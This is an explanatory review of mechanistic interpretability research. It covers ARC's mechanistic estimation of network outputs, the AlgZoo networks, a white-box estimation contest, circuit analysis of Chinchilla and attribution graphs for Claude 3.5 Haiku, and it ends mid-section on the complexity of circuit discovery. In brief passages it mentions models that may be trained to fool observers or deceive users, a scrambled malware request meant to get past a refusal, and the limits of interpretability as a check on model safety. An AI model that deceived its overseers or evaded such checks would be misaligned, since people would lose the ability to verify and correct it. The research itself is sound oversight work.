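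Loosely, an estimator is mechanistic if it deduces a network's average output from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a network takes n bits, a simple argument gives an average output of 0, and the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the checks only change its estimate for those 100 inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short reason why, and the estimator may answer 1 only after it is given that reason.

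ARC still allows a mechanistic estimator to choose at random which parts of a system to examine, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from those parts to the rest. Likewise, if two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator can't extrapolate that correlation to other inputs. This rule excludes much of the evidence in ordinary circuit analysis, which relies on averages over a sample of inputs.

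These examples are clear enough to guide research, and ARC says it has strong views about what qualifies. People outside ARC would find borderline cases harder to judge, so no one could yet formally prove or refute the principle.

### AlgZoo: three networks of increasing size

In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks on which people can try out these standards. ARC has spent longest on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of hidden activations h:

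new h = max(0, A × old h + B × next number)

After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer.

The smallest network has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to an easy-to-follow version with hand-set weights that is always right. After this version reads x₀ and x₁, one neuron holds max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the other holds max(0, x₀ − x₁). The active neuron shows which number is smaller.

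The difference between the trained network's two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always the one that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. ARC used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

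ARC counted the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions;
- 22 bits for the close match in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly had to supply about that much optimisation to make the coefficients match. This judgement is loose, because nobody measured the optimisation separately.

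The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through every region would already take too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to combine cases. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than for the first one. It also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

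The third network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters. It is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC turned to something closer to ordinary circuit analysis and found approximate roles for five neurons:

| Neuron | Approximate activation |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one (or 0, if none is positive) |
| 4 | How much the latest number raises that maximum |
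| 7 | The maximum so far, minus the latest number |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving the second-latest number out of the maximum |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving the third-latest number out of the maximum |

Maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC could hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

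ARC counts its explanation as incomplete, though many papers would present it as successful because the roles come from the weights, fit together, and led to a working copy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle. ARC also did not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the copy, or work out how the approximation errors add up. Because of these gaps, it has no adequate estimate of the 95.3%.

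### What an estimate of the 95.3% would have to beat

Each random input is either right or wrong, so the variance is 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045. With N inputs, the typical error of sampling is the square root of 0.045/N. One run takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, which gives the following targets:

| Random inputs | Typical error (percentage points) | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 290,000 |
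| 10,000 | 0.21 | 29 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 2.9 billion |

The hand-built copy shows how demanding this is. If we assumed that the trained network was as accurate as the copy, we would estimate 99%, which is 3.7 points too high. Sampling about 33 inputs gives a typical error of the same size, and a computer can run that many almost instantly.

ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests adding noise to the weights and measuring the average squared error over many noisy versions. ARC would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major breakthrough.

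Several people have informally taken up the challenge and extended the description. One found that the activations of four neurons closely fit a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, and that the network becomes perfectly accurate when all numbers except the largest two are set to zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause the errors. Neither result is an estimate of accuracy. A mechanistic estimate would require deducing these regularities from the weights instead of observing them on sample inputs.

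The 432-parameter network is therefore a sobering case, though what it shows depends on the standard for judging explanations. People can say a good deal about what its parts do, but they can't yet use that knowledge to predict how often it fails as efficiently as they could by running it.

### Success on wide random networks

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights and n neurons in every layer. The task is to use the weights of one such network to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

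In the first layer, a neuron's average activation can be calculated from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without running the network. Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent, normally distributed inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. If each input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron then replaces negative totals with zero, so its average activation is about 0.399 times that standard deviation, or about 1.99.

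Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer exactly normal. The method therefore summarizes each layer's activations by their cumulants, which it passes to the next layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The method keeps cumulants up to some order K, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows.

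For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small ε, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version is faster than sampling by a factor of about n:

sampling: time of order n²/ε²

best version: time of order n/ε²

The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it.

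The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it outputs 1 only when a total exceeds 3, which makes the average output the small probability of that happening. Sampling with N inputs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, the new method had a relative error under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times below that threshold.

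Random networks are the easy case, however, because they contain no learned structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case in a proof by induction. The method can drop most high-order cumulants because they are small when the weights are random. Training can make particular cumulants large and important, and an estimator would then need an explanation to determine which ones to keep. The result shows that deduction can beat sampling, but it is little evidence that anyone can find and use the structure in a trained network. ARC says it has yet to fully understand a single non-trivial example of that problem, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be a serious warning sign.

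### A contest that sampling has been winning

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on these estimates. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and a fixed budget of arithmetic. Programs score better for lower squared error on the last layer, with a bonus for using less of the budget. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. ARC said at the start that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

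The warm-up round used eight layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32 layers. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of methods published by others, reports that a method tracking only averages and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The organisers' own third-order method gave a 46-fold gain at four layers but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32, where it also became unstable. Deduction was more useful as an aid to sampling, for example in identifying neurons that are almost always off and don't need samples. The survey used a language model to digest the write-ups, and it may be missing the best approach because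 the leading entrants had published nothing.

For Phase 2, which accepts entries until 17 October 2026, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of these methods depends on the number of layers L and the width n through (L/n)ᴷ. L/n was 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks on which their method beat sampling. If a deductive method wins Phase 2, that would therefore fit what ARC already knows, and would not show that the problem with depth is solved. The organisers still expect 16 layers to be a challenge.

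### Is an accurate number what people want?

A person who asks how a network works may not be satisfied with its average accuracy. An accuracy estimate of 95.3% doesn't show which inputs the network fails on, or why. The Clock and Pizza networks both add numbers perfectly, so their accuracy estimates would be the same, even though removing parts of them makes them unreliable in different ways.

ARC has a partial answer, because the context variable requires one explanation to support estimates in many situations. For example, if the context specifies the difference between the two numbers, the estimator has to predict performance at each difference. An explanation that can do this for every kind of context contains a lot of information about the mechanism. But someone still has to choose the questions and state them mathematically, which is simple for the position of the second-largest number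 and much harder for deception or harm. ARC says it has recently spent very little time on what a powerful model should be aligned to.

The inputs also need a precise description. Analysing a model's weights can't show, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, reasoning that training may have optimised the model to fool observers but nobody has optimised the world to do so.

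The other objection is that nobody may be able to read the explanation. ARC accepts this. It expects that the full explanation of a network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and that an algorithm would use it instead. ARC even doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. Such an explanation could meet the matching sampling principle and still be of little use for scientific insight or for finding which part of a model to repair.

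Such an explanation could be enough to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, if there is good reason to trust the estimate. People could not check the explanation by reading it, and ARC does not require the estimator to verify it either. In the version that follows training, trust would rest on a guarantee about average error across training runs. Experiments can add support only where the true value is known. Wu and colleagues compared their main estimates with averages over about 17 billion random inputs, but an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would almost certainly not occur in such a sample. For events that rare, which matter most to ARC, people would have to trust the theory behind the estimator, including a notion of "mechanistic" that still has no definition.

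ARC may leave the understanding of individual networks to algorithms, but it still wants people to understand why those algorithms work. Besides the prizes for the best scores, its contest has a prize for the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the estimation problem. Under the *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC chooses the winner at its own discretion and is less interested in opaque code that a language model has optimised.

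## Case studies of circuit analysis in large language models

ARC has not fully explained a network with 432 parameters, yet other researchers have traced circuits in language models more than a hundred million times larger. They can do this because they aim for less complete explanations. A typical study describes only the main steps behind one behaviour, or behind the model's answer to a single prompt.

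Analyzing a circuit involves running a tool that finds the relevant parts of the model, interpreting what the tool finds, and checking that interpretation against the model. A computer does most of the first step, so that step could become quick for large models while interpretation and checking stay slow.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) was an early test of circuit analysis on a large model and is now mainly of historical interest. It studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers topics from school biology to accounting.

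To answer such a question, a model has to know which answer is right and then output the letter next to it. Smaller models in the Chinchilla family failed at outputting the right letter. The table compares their accuracy when the researchers scored the letter and when they scored the text of the answer. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Parameters | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
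| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not pick the letter of the correct answer. It also did no better than chance on artificial questions that only required matching an option to a given word. Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied how the largest model picks the letter, and left aside how it determines which answer is correct.

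They started with the parts that affect the output directly. Because a transformer adds up the outputs of its heads and MLPs, they could calculate each part's contribution to a letter's logit from a single run:

contribution = (output weights for the letter × the part's output) / scale

The scale is a number the model uses to keep its activations at a standard size. The researchers then subtracted each part's average contribution to A, B, C and D, which left only its preference for one letter over the others. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the activations of these 45 parts from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

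The team sorted the 32 heads among the 45 parts by what they attend to:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right answer.
- Single letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the answer.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Amplification heads seem to strengthen information that is already present.

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Working backwards, the team found other heads, called content gatherers, that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads seem to use this information to find the matching label.

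The existing techniques thus worked on a model of this size, but some of their results were hard to reconcile. Lieberum and colleagues found that the two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, and they had no satisfying explanation for this. They describe their results as relatively noisy and at times contradictory.

### What the correct letter heads represent

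The researchers found it harder to establish what information the correct letter heads use. An attention head compares a list of numbers from the current position, the query, with a list from each earlier position, the key, and attends most where the two match best. For the correct letter heads, the researchers could compress the part of these lists that varies between prompts to three numbers without harming performance. The keys for A, B, C and D then formed four tight clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron.

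This suggested that the heads represent "Nth item in a list". Replacing the line breaks between answers with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference. Heads that represent list position should also work with different labels, but when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

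The activations show a likely reason. With unfamiliar labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter. Attention depends on the product of the two, so halving both lengths would cut the part of the score that distinguishes the labels to a quarter. The heads seem to combine a general notion of position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D.

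The team also tried to describe the heads in a few lines of pseudocode, with variables such as the number of the correct item. They found that code could not easily express a feature that works fully for A to D, partly for other letters and hardly at all for numbers. Those differences could determine how the heads handle unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D. The short description is accurate enough for a diagram of the whole circuit, but predicting behaviour on unusual inputs still requires the linear algebra.

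Lieberum and colleagues studied six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, and examined mostly the last steps of the circuit. They called the work very labour-intensive and urged researchers to automate it.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that automates much more of the search. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token.

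The researchers begin by building a replacement model. They keep the original attention heads but replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This auxiliary network resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the MLPs will output instead of rewriting activations that already exist. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output ŷ of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over features from all layers up to that point:

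ŷ_ℓ = W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + W_ℓa_ℓ

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations in layer 1, and W₁ contains the weights from those features to layer ℓ. Training penalises both prediction errors and the number and strength of active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average.

For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were harder than average, because the researchers had excluded those on which the original was more than 80% confident.

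Researchers correct the mistakes of a model rebuilt from features by making a local version for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model's run. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they show how much the features leave out.

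Fixing the attention patterns also makes the connections between features simple to calculate:

effect of one feature on another = activation of the first × weight between them

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 units from features for Texas, 2.5 from features for naming a capital, and 0.5 from an error node. The total is 5, so a tenth of its input is unexplained.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it to the nodes and connections that most influence the output. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a score of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

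People then read examples of text that activate each feature, label it, and group features that play the same role on that prompt. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms. The researchers treated the three as one because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure whether their groups were sensible, and left readers to judge.

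Finally, they test the account on the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group of features and watching the effect on other groups and on the output.

### What the graphs revealed

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Their attribution graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used an intermediate step. But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step path.

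The method also revealed parallel paths in arithmetic. For 36 + 59, one set of features computed the final digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. It looks as if the model added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

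Addition is also a useful test of how well people label features, because the researchers could plot each feature's response to every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that many labels they had chosen by reading examples of text were wrong. They had thought one feature detected sums that end in 5, but it detects a 6 and a 9 in the inputs. No such plot exists for features related to refusing harmful requests, so similar mistakes in labeling them would be harder to notice.

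Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely. It also depends on the prompts they chose and on their own sense of satisfaction. Experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth give reason to distrust that sense. Even the successful cases covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

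When the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking can take longer. Anthropic estimates a total of a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. If every attempt took 90 minutes and a quarter succeeded, each satisfying explanation would take six hours before any checks, though it may take less if people give up on the failures sooner.

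### What a graph leaves out

The biggest omission is attention. A graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but not how the model knew that 1945 was right. Chinchilla's correct letter heads work through attention, so the newer method missed the step that the older one was designed to study. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate by hand, and found three features that respond to correct answers.

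*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. This makes the graphs more complete but gives people more to read. Attention between two positions depends on pairs of features, one from each position. With 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 such pairs.

The graphs also show only active features by default, although a model's answer can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active unless the model recognises something, such as the name Michael Jordan. To explain an invented answer, a researcher needs to know what switched these features off. The team found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up name, Michael Batkin. This requires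 someone to suspect what to compare, which gives up some of the benefit of a method that needs no hypothesis in advance.

Unusual prompts are also hard to analyze because the transcoder was trained on typical text. In one test, someone asked Claude to write malware and scrambled the spelling to disguise the request. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use similarly unusual text, so explanations may be missing where people most want them.

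Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the problem worse, because their features were more specialised.

### Why the replacement may work differently from the original

Matching the original's output does not show that the local replacement model uses the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a straight line that touches a curve at one point. For example, the line 2x − 1 touches the curve x² at x = 1, where both equal 1. They are still close at x = 1.1, where the line gives 1.20 and the curve gives 1.21, but at x = 3 the line gives 5 and the curve gives 9. Similarly, the local model matches the original on one prompt but may respond differently when something changes.

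The researchers measured this by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on the next few layers than for its effects many layers later. The researchers also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful guide to which connections matter, though it gets some wrong.

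Some choices that make a graph readable also make it less faithful. The team compared their cross-layer transcoder with one that handles each layer separately. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over many layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to follow, but it is wrong if the original model does go through the longer process.

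Researchers can avoid relying on a replacement model by making the language model itself easier to read. In weight-sparse training, developers force most of a network's weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. OpenAI published research on transformers of this kind in November 2025, and Barez and colleagues class the approach as interpretability by design. Researchers study the sparse network's circuits directly, so no replacement can distort them. But the explanation applies to the sparse network, and researchers would need separate evidence that an ordinary dense model does the task the same way.

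### Running the tool is getting cheaper

Most of the computation needed for attribution graphs goes into training the transcoder, which can then be reused for any number of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that lets outside researchers generate graphs for popular open-weights models themselves. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts an interface for exploring the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

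Circuits for a whole task, as opposed to a single prompt, are also becoming cheaper to find. Many methods estimate the effect of changing each part, which requires extra passes through the model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid this with a method called CircuitLasso. They run the model normally on many inputs, record the activations, and look for a small set of weights that predicts later activations from earlier ones:

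minimise: prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

A larger λ pushes more weights to zero, and each remaining weight becomes a connection in the circuit. On networks with planted circuits and on the indirect-object task, the method was about as accurate as leading intervention-based methods and took a fraction of the time. Yin and colleagues used it on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

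The method saves computation but gives weaker evidence about causes. Suppose that feature A drives both B and C, but A is missing from the data. B will then help to predict C, and the method may connect them even though B has no effect on C. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some connections may come from omitted parts, and they present the result as a map of the strongest dependencies, without claiming to measure causal effects. Researchers still have to test whether the important connections are causal. The computation can also grow quickly with the number of features, because connecting two layers with sparse autoencoders takes time proportional to the square of the dictionary's size.

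### Interpretation saves labour only when findings carry over

People could interpret large models much faster if the circuits they already understand in small models also appeared in large ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four simple tasks that included indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement. For each model, at many stages of training, a program searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

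The models that learned the indirect-object task used much the same steps, and all of them had name mover and S-inhibition heads. Individual heads changed function during training while the overall procedure stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady.

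A description of the procedure can remain useful even when a list of heads goes out of date, which is encouraging. But the researchers worked out the procedure in one small model and then measured how much each of its steps mattered in the others. The scores were generally above 50%, so the known steps are important in larger models, but those models may also use steps that nobody looked for. Some details also differed between models. The 160-million-parameter model, for example, did not use duplicate token heads, while larger ones did.

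Larger models also tended to use more parts for the same task. The correlation between model size and the number of parts in the circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. So a researcher may recognise the procedure in a larger model at once but still have more parts to examine.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter relative could not pick the right letter, so nobody could have found Chinchilla's circuit for that task by studying the smaller model. New models are often useful or dangerous because of abilities that smaller models lack, and people would have to interpret those abilities from scratch.

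Long answers take even more work. An attribution graph explains one token, so at one to two hours per graph, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. In practice, nobody would analyse every token, since many are uninteresting and neighbouring graphs probably have much in common. Still, Anthropic says that extending the method to the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning will require improving both the method and how people make sense of the results, perhaps with help from AI.

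Researchers can also save effort by using a coarser description. Barez and colleagues discuss circuit discovery separately from methods that explain a model's intermediate activations in ordinary language. One of these methods, LatentQA, fine-tunes a language model to describe activations. Such a description could reveal that a model represents the word "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it writes the line. A circuit would also have to show which features produced this candidate rhyme and how it affects the words that follow. The coarser description may be enough for researchers to notice something suspicious, but it does not explain the computation behind it.

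### Checking has not kept pace

A program can do some of the checking by removing thousands of features in turn and comparing the effects with a graph's predictions, which is how Ameisen and colleagues obtained their rank correlation. In their case studies, they used much coarser checks, usually changing whole groups of features at once and looking only at whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried the change at several layers and generally reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

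Some of these checks cannot fail, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's earlier layers at chosen values during the intervention to avoid counting a feature's effects twice. Direct effects within those layers are guaranteed to match the graph, so agreement there is not evidence for the graph. They give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento, because the procedure does not determine those in advance.

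A larger transcoder does not solve this problem. As the researchers added features, the replacement model reproduced the original's activations more accurately and the features became easier to interpret. But its reactions to interventions became slightly less faithful in direction, and the errors in their size grew. A team that judged its progress only by how well the replacement reproduces the original could therefore improve on that measure while its account of the mechanism became less reliable.

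A graph can reveal a worrying mechanism, which an intervention on the original model can then confirm. But Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss computation that matters for safety. They would treat a failure to find problems as only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

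## Theoretical arguments about whether explanations can keep up with model size

A trained person needs hours to interpret one prompt with an attribution graph. Better tools might reduce that time, but some critics doubt that tools are the main problem. They argue that an explanation of a large model would be too long for people to absorb, that finding it could take an impossible amount of computation, that a network could hide its algorithm, or that people could never check explanations fast enough.

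### How long would a full explanation be?

An informal estimate on an AI safety forum puts a nearly complete explanation of a model with a trillion parameters at 100 million words or more, which is about 200,000 pages. The author had a demanding standard in mind. People should understand almost any randomly chosen part of the model, well enough to build a replacement that performs as if it had received 90% of the original's training computation. The calculation is

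words = parameters × bits per parameter / compression / bits per word

100 million = 10¹² × 1 / 1,000 / 10

Ten bits per word is equivalent to choosing each word from about 1,000 equally likely options. The total of 100 million words also requires one bit per parameter, an assumption the author did not state. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, which would give 1.6 billion words, but a trained parameter probably carries less than 16 bits of information.

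The compression factor of 1,000 has the least support. The author reasoned that a few words can describe a lot of computation because explanations can rely on concepts people already have, and treated 1,000 as the most anyone could expect. Nobody has measured compression like this on a whole model. ARC's explanation of its 10-parameter network took about 40 bits, or four bits per parameter. That rate may not hold for larger networks, which may contain more repetition, but it shows how much the estimate depends on compression. The reading times below assume 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year.

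| Assumption | Words | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per parameter, compressed 1,000 times | 100 million | 3.3 years |
| 16 bits per parameter, compressed 1,000 times | 1.6 billion | 53 years |
| 4 bits per parameter, no further compression | 400 billion | 13,000 years |

If the lowest figure is right, a hundred people could divide up the 100 million words and read them in less than two working weeks. But somebody would have to write and check the explanation first, and the readers would then have to combine what they had learned. For example, whether a model deceives its users could depend on how a mechanism in one reader's share interacts with a mechanism in another's.

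Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers want a description of a huge model to be both highly detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims are incompatible. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved that problem long ago.

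They add that a short description keeps the general pattern but loses the exceptions, where risks often arise. For example, "Nth item in a list" describes Chinchilla's correct letter heads well for the labels A to D but not for other labels.

One reply is that the limit of a paragraph applies only to what one person can keep in mind at once, and a group of people can write down and consult more than that. Engineers, for example, maintain programs too long for any of them to memorize. They can do this because they can usually change one part of a program without rereading the rest, but nobody knows whether large networks can be divided into parts that are as independent.

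It is also doubtful that a short description of a network provides a simpler model of it. ARC discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games without human training data. In principle, the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, and together they are much shorter than the network. But nobody could use this description in place of the network, because running it means repeating the training. It also doesn't explain how AlphaZero chooses a move. A description can therefore be complete and short without helping anyone understand the network much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point about zip files, which compress data without making it easier to understand.

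Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue, by analogy with other complex systems, that researchers should study patterns across many neurons instead of circuits. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, which supports their view that individual parts reveal little. But this finding also suggests that models contain a good deal of redundancy, which would make a shorter explanation easier to find.

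### Reusable structure and concepts that people may lack

An explanation of a model need not grow in proportion to the number of parameters if the model reuses the same mechanisms many times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility. For example, a pendulum's equation and starting conditions can replace any number of measurements of its position. The world contains regularities like this, training data reflects them, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns them. This can make the network's explanation shorter too. In InceptionV1, one description covers all ten curve detectors once a reader knows the angle of each.

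Those angles still take up space, however:

length = shared rules + (number of instances × details per instance)

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model, has 30 million features. Even if the shared rules took no space and ten words could distinguish each feature from the others, the list would be 300 million words long, three times the forum's minimum for a trillion-parameter model. Some of those features may be redundant or artefacts of the method, so the real figure could be much lower. But reusing rules mainly shortens the description of each instance, while larger models also learn more facts and exceptions that no general rule can replace.

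People also need to understand the concepts an explanation uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network uses it and nobody could ever translate it into human terms. An unfamiliar concept isn't alien if people could learn it with effort. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that alien concepts don't matter much. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it.

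The principle is modelled on the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a similar result for explanation, in which people with notes, tools and enough time could understand any mind of a comparable class. They leave defining that class to later work, and say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They usefully state what interpretability needs to succeed, but give sceptics no reason to change their minds.

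Even a proof of the principle might not settle whether explanations can keep up in practice. The weak version allows people to miss some of a model's behaviour, which could include the exceptions that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. The strong version assumes enough time, which people may not have if developers replace a model every few months.

### Which questions about circuits are hard to compute

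An explanation could be short and readable and still be very hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They treat a circuit as a set of neurons and state common questions about circuits as precise computational problems. One is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that, by itself, produces the network's output on a given input.

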